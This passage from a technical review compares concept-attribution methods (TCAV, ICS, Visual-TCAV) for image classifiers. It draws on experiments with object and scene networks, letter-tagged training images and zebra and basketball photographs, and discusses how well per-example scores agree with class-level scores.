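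Training many CAVs and averaging their TCAV scores makes the result more stable, but it doesn't remove the disagreement between them. Suppose 70 of 100 CAVs give a score of 1 and 30 give a score of 0. The average is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a test against 0.5 finds a significant positive influence even though 30 of the CAVs indicate the opposite.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

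Schrouff and colleagues repeated the comparison on the object and scene networks described earlier. The BAM dataset has 10 kinds of object, 10 kinds of scene and 90,000 training images, balanced so that the object gives no information about the scene. The concept "dog" should matter for the object network but not the scene network, and the reverse should hold for "bedroom".

They measured this with a model contrast score, which is the concept's class score in the network that depends on the concept minus its highest score for any class in the network that doesn't. Only correctly classified images count. For TCAV, the ideal contrast is 0.5, because the concept should score 1 in the first network and a neutral 0.5 in the second. For ICS, a larger contrast is better. The table gives the range of median contrasts in a ResNet50 for three objects and three scenes. ICS uses the concept-forgetting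 baseline.

| Layer | Concepts | TCAV (ideal 0.5) | ICS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Third block | Objects | 0.04 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Third block | Scenes | 0.29 to 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Fourth block | Objects | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Fourth block | Scenes | 0.42 to 0.56 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| Fifth block | Objects | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Fifth block | Scenes | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
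| Last layer | Objects | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Last layer | Scenes | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.83 to 0.92 |

A TCAV contrast of 1.00 means the concept scored 1 in the network that relies on it and 0 in the other. The score of 0 is wrong for an irrelevant concept, because it indicates a consistently negative influence rather than no influence.

Schrouff and colleagues conclude that averaged ICS is more faithful than TCAV. The results support this for the last layer and the fifth block, where ICS clearly separated the two networks for all six concepts. In the fourth block, the median TCAV scores were fairly close to the ideal, although scores varied widely between CAVs. ICS scores for objects were near zero there, so ICS missed concepts the object network needed. One likely reason is that the concept classifiers couldn't identify objects well in earlier layers.

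The size of the ICS contrast in the last layer depends heavily on the baseline, as the earlier "backpack" result showed. With a black-image or maximum-entropy baseline, the contrast was much smaller but still above zero for all six concepts, so ICS favoured the right network each time.

The contrast score may be somewhat unfair to TCAV. It subtracts the concept's highest score across the second network's 10 classes. When a concept's TCAV scores jump between 0 and 1, a score of 1 for just one class is enough to reduce the contrast to zero. Near-zero ICS values don't have this problem, because even the highest of them is small.

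### Networks trained with letter tags

De Santis and colleagues compared the rules on their letter-tag networks. They trained five networks, with the matching tag on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They then tested each network on 200 images per class with the wrong tag. Cucumbers had the taxi tag "T", zebras had the cucumber tag "C" and taxis had the zebra tag "Z". High accuracy on these images means the network relied more on the object than the tag.

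Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks labelled as taxis, matching the tag. The averaged Visual-TCAV contributions mostly followed the accuracy. For instance, as accuracy fell, the contribution of the zebra itself fell and that of the "C" tag rose. The "Z" tag contributed almost nothing in the fully tagged network, which had never learned to use it.

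For the network trained without tags, TCAV gave high scores to the objects and neutral or negative scores to the tags, as expected. For the other four networks, it gave high scores to both. These scores didn't reflect the shift from relying on objects to relying on tags that the falling accuracy revealed.

If these networks end with an average over positions and a single linear layer, the TCAV score for any one CAV at the last convolutional layer can only be 0 or 1. The score then can't rise gradually as the network relies more on a tag, so it could hardly have done better at that layer.

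The comparison is limited because accuracy on wrongly tagged images shows whether the prediction follows the object or the tag, but not how much each contributes. The taxi images are also a weak test, because their tag had little effect on the networks' predictions. The high accuracy on these images in the first four networks shows that those networks could recognise a taxi, but not that they would still have done so with a tag that influenced their predictions.

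Kim and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about TCAV with a similar design. They trained four networks on the same three classes. Each training picture contained a written caption, and the reliability of the captions differed between networks. They tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture concept both stayed high. For cucumbers, both rose as the training captions became less reliable.

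The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their different results. Kim and colleagues placed the captions at the bottom of the picture, whereas the tags varied in size and position. Removing a caption is also a different test from adding a misleading tag. In some settings, TCAV can track how much a network relies on a concept, but the tag experiment shows that an analyst can't assume it will.

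### Zebras and basketball

The correct answer isn't known for networks trained on ordinary photographs, but tests on them show how often the choice of rule matters in practice. Schrouff and colleagues scored five concepts on 100 zebra photographs at the last layer of an EfficientNet-B3. TCAV and averaged ICS both gave high scores to "zebra", "striped" and "horse". Tests on three other networks gave consistent results.

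The rules differed on "dotted" and "zigzagged", which had TCAV scores of 0.18 and 0.0002. Taken at face value, these scores mean that more dots or zigzags would lower the zebra output for most photographs. The ICS values for both concepts overlapped those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, so they provided no evidence of a contribution. The two results are compatible because adding zigzags to a zebra could lower the output even if the photograph already has so few that they contribute almost nothing.

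For the class "basketball", the choice of rule could change an analyst's conclusion about bias. Schrouff and colleagues tested four concepts from the game and two that described the players' perceived gender and race:

| Concept | Accuracy of concept classifier | TCAV score | Averaged ICS |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ball | about 99% | 1.00 | Highest |
| Hoop | about 99% | 1.00 | Second |
| Floor, jersey | about 99% | 1.00 | Lower |
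| Perceived gender | 94% | 0.85 | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Perceived race | 75% | 0.91 | Not distinguishable from chance |

TCAV gives all four game concepts the maximum score, so it can't rank them. Its scores also suggest that gender and race influence the prediction almost as consistently as the ball does. ICS ranks the game concepts and finds no clear contribution from gender or race. A plausible explanation for the ball's high score is that many of the training photographs for this class show only a ball.

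The ICS result is weak evidence that the network is unbiased. The race classifier was only 75% accurate, and a poorly estimated CAV can make ICS very small even when the concept matters. The network also correctly classified a few hand-picked photographs of players from minority groups, but Schrouff and colleagues say this doesn't prove it is free of bias.

### What TCAV claims to measure

Many of these results count against TCAV only if its score is meant to measure the size of an effect. Kim and colleagues define the score using only the signs of effects, so a network that has learned to use both the taxi and its tag should have high scores for both. De Santis and colleagues accept that TCAV can show whether a network has learned to associate a concept with a class.

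Sensitivity can also reveal effects that an average contribution hides. Suppose the basketball logit rises by 0.2 for each unit along a CAV that points from women to men. Photographs of men lie one unit from the baseline in the direction of "man", and photographs of women lie one unit in the opposite direction, so each photograph of a man has a contribution of +0.2 and each photograph of a woman −0.2. With equal numbers of both, the average contribution is zero, although gender makes the logit 0.4 higher for men than for women. The TCAV score is 1, which correctly indicates that the network is sensitive to gender. Averaging the contributions separately for men and women would also reveal the bias. Schrouff and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of ICS values, where such a large split would have been visible.

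This defence has two weaknesses. First, Kim and colleagues describe TCAV as measuring the "relative importance" of concepts and call "striped" the most important concept for zebras, so readers who compare the sizes of TCAV scores are following the original paper. Second, TCAV can also fail as a test of sensitivity. When Schrouff and colleagues resampled the example pictures, the scores for irrelevant concepts flipped between 0 and 1.

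The CAV may cause some of these failures. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues built a case in which the output didn't depend on the concept, so the correct TCAV score was 0.5. The pattern vector, or difference of means, consistently gave this score. With the classifier's vector, the sensitivity changed with a parameter that should have had no effect. In other tests, where the networks did depend on the concept, the pattern vector gave the strongest possible TCAV result for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier's vector understated the dependence. A better vector may therefore improve TCAV as a test of sensitivity, though the score would still not measure how large the sensitivity is.

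### When one image departs from its class

An image's score can differ from the class average because the network processed the image differently, or because of errors in the CAV and arbitrary choices in the method. The two scores are comparable only if they use the same layer, baseline and kind of value. For example, a sensitivity of 0.4 for one image and a TCAV score of 0.9 for its class are on different scales, so the difference between them is not meaningful. ICS and Visual-TCAV make the comparison easier because their class scores are averages of their image scores.

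The next step is to find out whether the difference persists when the CAV changes. Suppose three CAVs, each trained on a different sample of example pictures, give these scores:

| CAV | Score for the image | Class average | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The image scores about 0.09 above the class average with each of the three CAVs, which is good evidence that the difference is real. Comparing the ranges would hide this difference, because the image's scores run from 0.10 to 0.50 and overlap the class averages. Most of that variation comes from the CAV and affects the image and the class alike. A real analysis would need many more than three CAVs. It would also be worth repeating the comparison at a neighbouring layer, because Nicolson and colleagues found that layers can disagree.

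A stable difference can still be unremarkable. If the scores in a class follow a bell curve, about 5 in 100 images will lie more than two standard deviations from the average, so an analyst who picks the most extreme of 200 images will almost always find one that looks unusual. The difference becomes a finding when its explanation also holds for images the analyst hasn't examined.

Schrouff and colleagues' zebra photographs suggest that an example's score can differ from the class average because of how visible the concept is in the image. As the camera moved closer and the stripes became easier to see, the score for "striped" rose above the class average and the score for "horse" fell. But the three photographs were hand-picked. Measuring the size of the zebra in all 100 photographs and correlating it with the "striped" score would be a much stronger test. For a single important image, the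 analyst can also edit the concept and check whether the output changes as the score predicts.

Class averages can also make people overlook an exception. In Schrouff and colleagues' user study, some participants said they had weighted each picture's scores by the class-level scores, so a positive score for "animal" counted for more than a negative score for "colour". This weighting is sensible for typical pictures but risky for a misclassified one, where the cause may be a concept that has almost no effect on the rest of the class.

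### How often the two levels agree

No large study appears to have measured how often per-example concept scores agree with class-level scores across many concepts and networks. Existing comparisons cover a few dozen concepts at most, so analysts have little basis for judging whether a given amount of disagreement is normal.

Several recent papers come close to testing whether per-example and class-level scores agree. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses altered versions of a text to estimate the effect of changing a concept, both for a single text and on average. It then checks whether explanations at each level match these effects and rank the concepts in the right order, but it doesn't compare the two levels with each other. Two methods could do equally well on average and still disagree about many individual texts.

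*Hide and Seek* (2026) ranks concepts for whole classes and compares the rankings with known answers on photographs of faces and everyday scenes. For single images, it relies on visual inspection of the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring images for each of four pairs of class and concept. *E-TCAV* (2026) defines an "agreement score", but it compares the TCAV scores of two layers:

$$\bar{A}(l_1, l_2) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{C} \big(1 - |\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,l_1} - \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,l_2}|\big)$$

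where $n$ is the number of concepts. Two layers can have an agreement of 1 and still disagree about most images. If 50 of 100 images have a positive sensitivity at one layer and the other 50 have one at the next, both TCAV scores are 0.5, although the two layers disagree about the sign for every image.
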